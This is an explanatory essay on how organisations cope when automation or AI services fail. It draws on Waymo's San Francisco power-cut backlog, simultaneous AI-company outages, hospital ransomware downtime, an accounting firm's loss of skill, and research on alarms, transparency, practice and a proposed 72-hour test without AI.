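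These failures are still mostly hypothetical. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a paper from the British research programme Project Bluebird, no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. Current tools identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. Controllers therefore still make these decisions every day, and traffic has to stay within what they can handle.

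*Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) presents an early-stage system from the European CODA project that tries to predict when a controller's workload will peak and then switches on AI tools to help. This should leave controllers more practice than permanent automation would. But the tools would run only at busy times, so if a control centre accepted more traffic because it counted on them, a failure would return the work to controllers when they were busiest.

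Controllers want limits on what they hand over to automation. For *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) held workshops with experts to find out what they would accept, including when control should transfer and how far ahead they need to see the automation's planned actions. The resulting design restricts automation to supporting tasks. Another European project, EHRA, plans to measure how advanced automation affects controllers' workload, vigilance and cognitive skills, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

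### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's AI kept working. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer.

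The remote workers advise the cars but do not drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer specific questions and don't watch the cars continuously, and that the car can use or reject their advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* describes one limited exception. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo told a US senator that they had never done this outside training.

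The case shows what can happen when people have to handle the exceptions for a large automated fleet and the exceptions all come at once. It was not a full takeover, because nobody drove the vehicles remotely.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers began to take longer. Some cars stopped at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or bringing them back more quickly. In its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created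 the backlog.

The backlog formula would predict the calm afternoon. A queue can stay short while requests multiply, as long as they arrive more slowly than staff can answer them. Once they arrive faster than that, the queue grows quickly.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported at least 63 such retrievals. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars. Waymo's count includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights.

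Staff usually keep up because the cars have trouble at different times, but they can fall behind like this when many cars have trouble at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each have a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, and each answer takes a minute. On average, 8 cars ask at once. If their problems are unrelated, more than 17 will ask in fewer than one minute in 500, so 17 staff would seem to be enough even after years of ordinary days. If a power cut then raises the chance to 10% for every car, about 80 will ask in the same minute, and 63 of them will have to wait.

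In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars if the whole fleet was on the road. The company did not say how many were on duty during the power cut, and at a city hearing in March it declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars. It also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot calculate how far demand exceeded capacity.

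The requests were also not independent. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. An answer that normally takes seconds might then have no effect until somebody freed the car in front.

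Calls from outside added to the load. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and in at least one case emergency personnel were on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

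The remote staff had too many requests to answer. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation for the delays, because answering the cars' requests was their normal job. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. City supervisors asked when Waymo would have enough operational capacity to respond faster, but the company did not give a date.

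## Can an organisation keep working by hand for hours, days or longer?

Waymo ended its overload by suspending the service. A hospital can't send its patients home because a computer has failed, and an accounting firm still has to file its clients' tax returns. These organisations may have to work by hand until the system comes back, and usually nobody knows when that will be.

Not knowing how long an outage will last causes trouble from the first hour. Switching to manual work takes effort, so a manager who expects the system back in 20 minutes will reasonably tell her staff to wait. If she keeps expecting this for three hours, her staff will start manual work with a three-hour backlog.

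### What a long outage adds

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for holidays and illness. If working by hand takes six people on duty instead of three, the organisation needs about 25 people instead of 13. It can cover the extra posts for one evening by asking the day shift to stay on, but not for a week.

Tired people also work worse. Williamson and Feyer reported in 2000 that people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did as badly on some tests as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. US rules normally limit nuclear plant operators to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. An operator who works 16 hours on the first day of an emergency can therefore work at most ten on the second. Practice during the outage may offset some of the effects of tiredness.

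Software also passes work between teams. When it stops, somebody has to walk a blood result to the ward or phone the warehouse, and has to know who needs the information. New staff may never have learned who that is, because the system always sent it.

After the system returns, staff still have to enter what they wrote on paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital department fills in 600 paper records a day for five days, and each takes three minutes to type in. That is 150 hours of typing. If the staff can spare a total of 15 hours a day, the backlog takes ten days to clear. Until then the electronic record is incomplete, so an AI system that reads it may be missing inputs. In Kopanitsa's study, an intensive care model's risk estimates became less accurate when inputs were missing.

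Customers of an AI company also have less control over the recovery than firms that run their own servers. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the market research firm IDC points out that a customer can keep copies of its prompts and past outputs but can't restore the model. He also advises checking an AI system's output after a recovery, since the same input doesn't always produce the same result. Those checks take up the time of staff who have just spent days doing the job by hand.

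### Three AI companies on one morning

On 3 September 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed at the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The table combines times from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

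| Company | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Fixed | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure problem |
| xAI (Grok) | About 6:30 am | 10:05 am | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | About 7:43 am | 9:15 am | A routing error, followed by more errors |

OpenAI fixed the routing error at about 8:17, but its services had more errors afterwards. It is uncertain when these ended, because OpenAI's incident notice confirms the recovery without giving a time, and the monitoring service Pulsetic's log, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), puts the end of the incident 40 minutes later than ITPro does. With either end time, the three companies' problems overlapped for about an hour and a half.

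For many customers this was a partial failure. According to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, most Claude models had recovered by 8:25, while two versions of Claude Opus still had errors. The outage could therefore have affected two offices using Claude differently, depending on which model their software called. Some customers may not have known that they depended on these companies. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reported that Cursor, a coding tool built on several companies' models, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude.

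The obvious precaution is a contract with a second AI supplier. If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But their failures may be linked. Anthropic rents a whole data centre from SpaceX, which apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage. A common cause for the failures is plausible but unconfirmed. A second supplier can also fail because too many users switch to it. Claude went down for about two days in March 2026, when many people were leaving ChatGPT, and the head of Claude Code blamed a sharp rise in users, according to Highload's *Вже не можу писати код вручну* (Ukrainian for "I can no longer write code by hand").

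### How customers coped

There seem to be no measurements of how organisations managed on 3 September. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, so many people noticed the outage, but the reports don't show what they did next. An analyst interviewed by ITPro listed ways downtime can harm a business, including lost revenue and delayed decisions, but gave no figures for that morning. Most of what people have published about other AI outages is also commentary. After Claude failed in February 2026, a startup founder joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, and NDTV put the figure in the headline *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*.

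During the March outage, a senior developer at Meta switched to tasks that involved no coding, according to Highload's retelling of a Business Insider article. He said that he still had the skill to write code by hand but that it would have taken longer. Postponing the work is sensible for an outage of a few hours and takes no manual skill, but it becomes less practical the longer the outage lasts. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes an incident later in March that took nearly ten hours to resolve, which is longer than a working day, although errors had returned to their normal level before the end.

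Better evidence comes from Italy, where programmers lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 because of a data protection dispute. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. Italian users released about half as much software as expected for two working days, then their output recovered.

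By contrast, a later analysis of the same ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no consistent loss of output among experienced programmers. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, though the effect shrank after the first days. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the number of users as 36,000 and adds that experienced programmers were slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging.

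Neither analysis found a lasting collapse, but the review also explains why the ban was a weak test. It was short, some programmers got around it, and nobody knows how many had been using ChatGPT. Those who had been using it had started at most four months earlier, with a much less capable model than today's. They had little time to lose their programming skills, so their quick recovery is little evidence of how well people would cope after letting AI write most of their code for years.

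### Hospitals without their computers

Hospitals provide the best evidence on outages that last for days or weeks, because they keep treating patients and record the outcomes. In these cases they lost general computing, such as patient records, laboratory systems and sometimes telephones, not just AI.

Hospitals plan for short failures of their record systems, but staff don't always carry out the plans. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched about 80,000 safety reports from a group of US hospitals and found 76 that explicitly concerned such failures. Almost half of these involved laboratory orders and results, and in 46% the hospital had no procedure for the situation or staff did not follow it. The reports are a selection of things that went wrong, so they don't show how often downtime goes smoothly.

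Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, compared laboratory work at two hospitals when the electronic record system was running and when it was down. Results took 62% longer on average during downtime. Staff blamed many of the delays on forms that colleagues had filled in wrongly or incompletely, so delays came from passing work along as well as from doing it. The 62% is a rough figure because the same paperwork problems left gaps in the researchers' data.

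Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money to unlock them, last longer. In May 2021, one disabled a group of hospitals in San Diego for about a month. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two nearby emergency departments that the attack had not hit.

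| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 min | 31 min |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Median stay of patients who were then admitted | 614 min | 822 min |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

The attacked hospitals kept going partly because ambulances took patients to other hospitals. That is possible when a computer failure affects only one hospital group. If every hospital in a city relied on the same AI supplier, they could all lose its service on the same morning, as the customers of three companies did in September, and no hospital nearby would have room for the extra patients.

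*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) provides the clearest evidence on deaths. The researchers linked ransomware attacks on US hospitals to the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. The hospitals treated 17 to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. To compare death rates fairly, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because turning ambulances away changes the mix of patients admitted afterwards. About 4 in 100 of these patients died in hospital during an attack, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. The researchers estimated that attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients.

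*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no difference in deaths at infected English hospitals in the week of the 2017 attack, although they admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. Admissions fell less than in the American attacks, which suggests a milder disruption, and one week of data could easily miss a rise of one death per hundred patients. The American and English results are compatible if the danger depends on how much a hospital loses and for how long.

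In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for several London hospitals, and disrupted testing for months. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

There seems to be no comparable study of a hospital that lost only its AI. Losing AI alone should be less disruptive hour for hour, since staff would still have the patient's history, the laboratory and the phones. But in one respect it may be harder to cope with than the ransomware studies suggest. A record system stores and transmits information but doesn't make the diagnosis, so the doctors in these hospitals had been using their own judgement every day until the attack. Doctors who had relied on AI for that judgement would lose the help and might not have kept the skill.

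### An accounting firm that gave up its software

The fullest account of an organisation in that position is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). It describes AccComp (a pseudonym), a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees that keeps accounts for other companies.

The software dealt with fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, which lose value over the years. Accountants spread this loss, called depreciation, over the life of each asset. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return. Unless somebody keeps track of the difference, it grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

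From 2008, the accountants only had to enter the price of each asset and choose a depreciation method. The software calculated everything else and filled in a report identical to the tax office's form. The vendor updated the software when the law changed, and it supplied answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask. It could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations.

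In 2015, AccComp's managers removed the software, although it had never broken down, because they wanted one standard accounting system for the whole company. They did not realise how much the old software had been doing. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

The accountants no longer knew how to calculate and report some kinds of depreciation. The old software had automatically recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, and the accountants did not know that anyone had to do this. Nobody did it until clients and the tax office asked why the balance sheets did not match. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

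The loss was a kind of silent failure by people. The 2023 paper has the questions arriving some months after the change. An earlier paper on the same firm, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues' *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), reports that the entries had been missing for two years. (The papers also disagree about how long the firm had used the software, seven years or more than ten.)

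### How the skill disappeared

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two loops. In the first, an accountant relies on the software because the work is tedious. She sees no mistakes in its output, so she stops checking it and keeping track of the rules behind it. As her understanding fades, the work looks even harder to do by hand, and she relies on the software more. One accountant recalled that she often stopped listening during training on new tax rules, since the software would apply them anyway. Another copied the software's suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office.

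The second loop involves the managers. The software saved time and caused no complaints, so they saw no reason to insist on training or test anyone's knowledge. They made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. That accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, and much of the remaining knowledge went too.

Each loop hid the other because the accountants had no errors to warn them and the managers had no test results. The loops don't apply to everyone, since one accountant had never done this work before the software arrived and so had no skill to lose.

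### How the firm recovered

AccComp first paid the software's vendor to find the missing entries and produce correct tax reports. An accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. Meanwhile, her colleagues taught themselves the rules from manuals and tax law. They could still open old client files in the discontinued software, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked out how it had reached its figures.

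The managers made outside training compulsory, held workshops on example cases, and had the accountants write manuals. Skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the firm stopped using the software. The work also took far more time than before. One accountant, who had previously handled fixed assets as a side task, now spent most of her time on them. The firm then tried to automate some repetitive steps again, while expecting the whole team to understand the rules.

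### What one firm can establish

The case shows that professionals can lose the skills for part of their job without noticing, and that their employer can miss it too. It is not evidence of how often or how fast this happens. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four employees had experienced the loss themselves, and they described events from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the years with the software. The new system or the key employee's departure may have caused some of the trouble, and the researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no similar firm that kept its software for comparison.

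The researchers also found the case by chance. Esko Penttinen told TechRadar (*Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*) that an accountant had mentioned the removal of the software in passing, and that organisations are usually reluctant to discuss such failures. Similar cases may therefore be more common than the published ones suggest, but a case that comes to light because things went badly is also likely to be worse than average. Frimpong (2026) argues more generally in *AI Debris* that human ability doesn't simply come back when an organisation withdraws an AI system, but cites the 2018 paper about AccComp for this, so it isn't a second case.

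The software may not have been AI in the usual sense either. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call it cognitive automation, a term they also apply to programs that follow fixed rules. The case is still relevant to AI, though. The accountants stopped checking the software because it was nearly always right, and that reason applies equally to a good AI system.

AccComp had several advantages that an organisation facing a sudden outage would not. It chose the date, the vendor was still in business and willing to help, the old files were still readable, and no client needed an answer within minutes. Even so, nobody noticed the missing entries for months. If the software had failed for only a week, the accountants could have believed that they had coped. A 72-hour drill might have left them with the same impression unless somebody who knew the rules had checked their work.

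## What makes a takeover more likely to succeed?

Nobody at AccComp noticed the missing tax entries for months, because nothing drew attention to them. Operators can't take over until they know something has failed, so the first remedy is to make failures obvious.

### Making failures obvious

Engineers' lists of what people do better than machines often include graceful degradation, which means getting worse gradually under strain instead of stopping. Bainbridge did not want designers to copy this in automatic systems, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. She also wanted the automation to monitor the process it controls for unusual movements. For example, a controller may keep a tank at the right temperature by opening a cooling valve a little further every hour. A temperature alarm won't sound until the valve is fully open and can no longer compensate, but a valve alarm could sound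 hours earlier.

The equivalent for an AI decision system is an alarm on its inputs, because missing inputs can be visible long before the outcomes needed to check a prediction, as they were in Kopanitsa's study. The software could withhold a patient's risk score whenever too many recent measurements are missing, so that staff would notice a failure they might otherwise miss. But they would also lose some scores that were good enough, and would have to assess those patients themselves.

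Alarms also go off when nothing is wrong. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from CISA in the US, ASD's ACSC in Australia and other security agencies, warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime. Alarms that report faults in the AI itself have the same problem. Suppose an automatic check runs every hour and wrongly reports a fault 1% of the time, giving about 88 false alarms a year. If the system fails twice a year and the check catches both failures, only 2 of about 90 alarms are genuine, and staff will soon stop responding quickly.

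Requiring two bad readings in a row would cut false alarms to about one a year if false readings were unrelated to each other, but a real failure would take an hour longer to notice. False alarms often have a lasting cause, such as a slow network, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

An alarm also has to keep working when the automation it monitors fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Some people moved the arm by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After six faultless trials, the system received the wrong coordinates, and the line led into a table. The warning that the arm was near a hazard also failed. People who had followed the line themselves had little extra difficulty,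 but those with the autopilot did badly. One bad input could disable both the alarm and the automation, so an organisation that has installed an alarm may not have solved this problem.

Bainbridge similarly endorsed wiring the most important readings directly to the control panel and using the computer display only for detail. A hospital could likewise make sure that nurses can open laboratory results without going through the AI's dashboard.

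Two simpler ways of keeping operators watchful don't work well. Managers can make operators write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Managers could also make the automation fail more often, but then operators would stop trusting it.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Human factors researchers call automation transparent if operators can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. (Confusingly, some engineers use the word for automation that works so smoothly that its users don't notice it.)

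Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, use the Boeing 737 MAX to show the danger of hiding automation. The aircraft's larger engines made it more likely to climb too steeply, so Boeing added conventional, non-AI software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. Boeing presumed that the software would never need human intervention, and it left the software out of the crew manual and gave pilots no display of what it was doing. On two flights, a faulty sensor made the software push the nose down when it shouldn't have. The pilots fought it, but both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

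Operators who may have to take over from automation need to know that it exists and when it is acting. Hidden automation can still be a good choice in other cases. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car's skids and saves thousands of lives a year. It can stay hidden because no driver has to take over its work by hand.

However, showing operators more is not always better. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what automatic controllers and safety devices were doing to individual pieces of equipment, partly through symbols next to each piece. In the third, one automatic system carried out whole procedures, and two extra displays showed its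 current step, alerts, and past and planned actions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 studies, gives more detail about the results.

| Effect of more transparency | Individual equipment (experiments 1 and 2) | Whole procedures (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
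| Noticing abnormal readings | Better | Worse |
| Completing the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in one of the two | No difference |

The third experiment most resembles supervising an AI agent, so its result is discouraging. The crews also checked the plant's own readings less often when they had the extra displays, perhaps because they were watching the automation instead of the plant. But the third experiment had more powerful automation than the others and also put the information on separate screens, so we can't tell from Skraaning and Jamieson's results whether the extra information would have helped if it had appeared next to the equipment.

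The content of the message also seemed to matter. In the first experiment, the system reported which equipment had failed, and situation awareness didn't change. In the second, it also reported why the equipment had failed, and the operators rated their awareness higher. These self-ratings may partly measure confidence.

An air traffic experiment that Wickens describes is closer to a takeover. The 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience, used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. It was right every time until it recommended a manoeuvre that would have caused a second conflict. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes, which ordinary radar screens do not draw. The display helped a little while the software was right and much more at the first failure. It gave controllers a clear view of the facts they needed to judge the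 advice, but didn't explain the software's reasoning. They would still have needed those facts if the software had stopped altogether.

This suggests that designers should first improve the view of the process and only then add explanations of the AI. The evidence is thin, though. Twelve of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed did not use experts, and in six the participants watched the automation but never had to intervene. Only two of the studies found that transparency increased workload, so workload may be less of an obstacle than expected. It also seems unnecessary to let each operator choose how much to see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency made people more accurate in deciding when to use automation, but that letting them choose the level brought no further gain.

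### Returning tasks to people at intervals

Operators can also be kept involved in the process by giving them part of the work back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation like the one from 1993. People did other work while watching for engine faults that the automation missed. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over, and a control group never did.

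For the first 40 minutes, all the participants were bad at catching faults that the automation missed. Two groups then did ten minutes of manual work, and both caught significantly more faults afterwards. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the improvement at about 66%. They found no other study that directly tested whether this kind of arrangement helps people deal with automation failures.

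*Effects of scheduled manual driving on drowsiness* (Wu, Kihara and colleagues, 2019) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment that put 115 people in a simulated automated car for 31 minutes. Some drove by hand for ten minutes in the middle, then let the car drive for another ten before it signalled them to take over to avoid a collision. By then, the manual driving no longer reduced their drowsiness. Younger drivers who had driven by hand responded no differently from those who hadn't, while older drivers who had done so braked and steered more slowly.

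The two results are compatible. The flight participants had to notice a silent failure, and handling the engine task themselves may have reminded them where to look. The drivers got an explicit request, so they didn't have to notice anything on their own. Returning a task to people may therefore help them notice failures without making them respond faster.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of systems that shift work between people and machines. Safety and failure management were about 0.30 standard deviations better with these systems than with fixed arrangements (95% interval 0.05 to 0.55). At that difference, the average person with a shifting system would do better than about 62% of people with a fixed arrangement. But many of these systems shift work to the machine when people are busy, which is different from giving people regular practice. None of the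 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance afterwards; one found no difference and the other a slight decline.

Switching between automated and manual work can also disrupt people's thinking. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment in which this happened to students playing the video game Tetris, whether they were switching to automatic help or away from it. An organisation should therefore return tasks at a natural break, such as the start of a new case. When O'Hara and Higgins visited NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, in 2016, the company planned to build such breaks into its automation. The start-up process stopped at a series of checkpoints, where operators had to verify the last sequence before starting the next. NuScale also planned for operators to do some automated tasks by hand periodically, because they don't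 practise doing a step when they only check it.

In an office, an AI system could keep clerks in practice by hiding its suggestion on some cases until they have decided. If 40 claims arrive each hour and the system does this for one in 20, clerks judge 2 claims an hour unaided. At 4 minutes each, this takes about an hour of staff time over an eight-hour day. With three clerks, each gets about five practice cases a day and sees straight away whether the AI agreed. Somebody still has to check the disagreements, or clerks will learn to copy the AI's mistakes.

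### Practising without the AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some would welcome this, since she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov similarly proposes that airline pilots fly manually on a regular basis, both in training and on passenger flights when conditions are safe. This is a proposal, not a trial, so it doesn't show how much practice is enough.

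Practising on live work exposes other people to the operator's mistakes. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate was about eight percentage points higher with AI than before they had it. If the AI caused that difference, every 100 practice examinations without it would leave about eight more patients with undetected polyps. The hospital could reduce this harm by recording the AI's output, hiding it from the doctor, and letting a colleague check it before the examination ends. That would take the colleague's time, and the doctor might search less carefully knowing somebody would catch what she missed.

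Operators can practise safely on a simulator, and it doesn't always have to be elaborate. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures of a control panel are enough to train people to recognise some faults. Operators need a moving simulation to learn to recognise faults that appear as changes over time, and a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. For an insurance clerk, old claims with the AI's suggestions removed may be enough. The outcomes of those claims are known, so the office can also measure her errors.

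Engineers can't program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. Even when they can predict a fault, they may not know how the process would behave if that fault has never happened. Bainbridge proposed teaching operators general strategies and training them on faults that the trainer knows about but they don't. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

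Simulators also poorly reproduce the conditions around a failure. Participants expect something to go wrong, no customers phone, nobody is off sick, and the exercise usually ends before the backlog becomes serious. An unannounced drill at the real workplace tests more of these conditions, including whether the night shift can find the paper forms. If managers announce the drill, they may schedule their best people for it, and staff may study the procedure the evening before.

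A few people should know about an unannounced drill in advance, watch for a real emergency and be able to restore the AI at once. The organisation can begin with one team at a quiet hour, but it should also run drills at busy hours, when the same team may not cope. The drills should also vary the failure. In some, the screen could go blank, and in others the system could keep running on an old copy of the data, so that staff have to discover the problem. If a drill uses live cases, somebody must intercept the wrong output before it reaches a patient or customer.

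Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need people to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Managers are likely to find that hard to accept, because the system's record makes the training look unnecessary.

### Keeping the work within what people can do

Even well-trained staff may be too few to do all the work by hand, so a successful takeover may also need load shedding, which means deliberately refusing, delaying or simplifying work to keep demand within manual capacity. In the claims office described earlier, three clerks who are out of practice can clear only 30 of the 40 claims that arrive each hour. If a quarter of the claims are for less than £100, the office can pay those without checking them, which leaves the clerks with the 30 they can handle. If the small claims average £60 and one in ten is invalid, this costs about £60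 an hour, which is probably less than the backlog would cost.

If the office delays those claims instead, after eight hours it has a backlog of 80 to clear. It also has to choose which work to delay, which the AI may normally do. Before the system fails, managers should therefore write a simple rule for deciding what is urgent, because nobody will have time to agree on one afterwards.

A system can also hand back its work in stages. An AI that assigns ambulances could stop taking new calls but keep managing the ones it has already assigned, if the fault doesn't affect those. O'Hara and Higgins describe a reactor design in which the automation for normal operations switches to manual when it detects an abnormal condition, such as a reactor shutdown. Separate safety systems still act, but operators get routine work back when they already have much else to do. NuScale planned to reduce their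 workload with software that would silence the alarms on the affected unit and bring up the displays relevant to the cause.

Handing work back to operators in stages is a bad idea if the AI's output may be wrong, because checking doubtful advice adds to their workload. Switching the system off completely may be easier.

Reserve staff help only if they arrive in time and have practised. Together with the size of the backlog that the organisation can tolerate, their arrival time determines how much work it can safely accept:

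maximum arrivals per hour = manual capacity on duty + largest tolerable backlog / hours until reserves arrive

Assume the three clerks can clear 30 claims an hour, the office can tolerate a backlog of 20, and reserves need two hours to arrive. The limit is then 30 + 20/2 = 40 incoming claims an hour. Two reserve clerks working at the same speed would raise capacity to 50 an hour and, if claims kept arriving at 40 an hour, clear the backlog in another two hours. If no case can wait, as with aircraft about to conflict, the tolerable backlog is zero and the limit is the rate at which the people on duty can handle cases.

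If the AI could settle 200 claims an hour, a cap of 40 would waste 80% of its capacity. Most offices would do better to cap only urgent claims, meaning those that need a decision before the system is likely to return. They could then accept 200 claims an hour as long as no more than 40 were urgent.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

A company can have all of these measures on paper without knowing whether they work. A proposal from the AI safety community would require each organisation to show that it can operate for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors. Its most detailed example is chemical plants.

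Under the proposal, the plant first decides what will trigger a takeover. The trigger can be a fault in the AI or its data, a process approaching its safety limits, or an operator's judgement that the AI's advice doesn't match what is happening. Any one of these justifies switching the AI off or limiting it to giving advice. The operator at the console has the authority to do this without waiting for an AI specialist, and the shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off. Security staff investigate, but they can't veto an urgent safety decision.

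The plant also sets a target time for regaining stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and tests whether its operators can meet it. Before the AI takes over again, it runs without controlling the plant while people continue to operate it and compare the AI's choices with their own.

The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario involving a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling them. An AI has helped run the column for three years when it starts recommending increasingly aggressive settings, and the operators switch it off. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but take much longer, and a junior operator realises that she has never run it without the AI. No plant carried out this exercise, so it provides no evidence of how long operators would really take. Operators who talked through the scenario around a table could discover that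 they lack a procedure, but they couldn't measure how quickly they would control a real column.

The choice of 72 hours is somewhat arbitrary, but three days contain nine eight-hour shifts, so a test of that length would involve several crews and reveal problems with handovers and tiredness. It would still miss work that comes up only once a year. Running the test on a live plant could also be expensive or dangerous, so a sensible compromise might be to run the full 72 hours in a simulator and test shorter periods on the plant.

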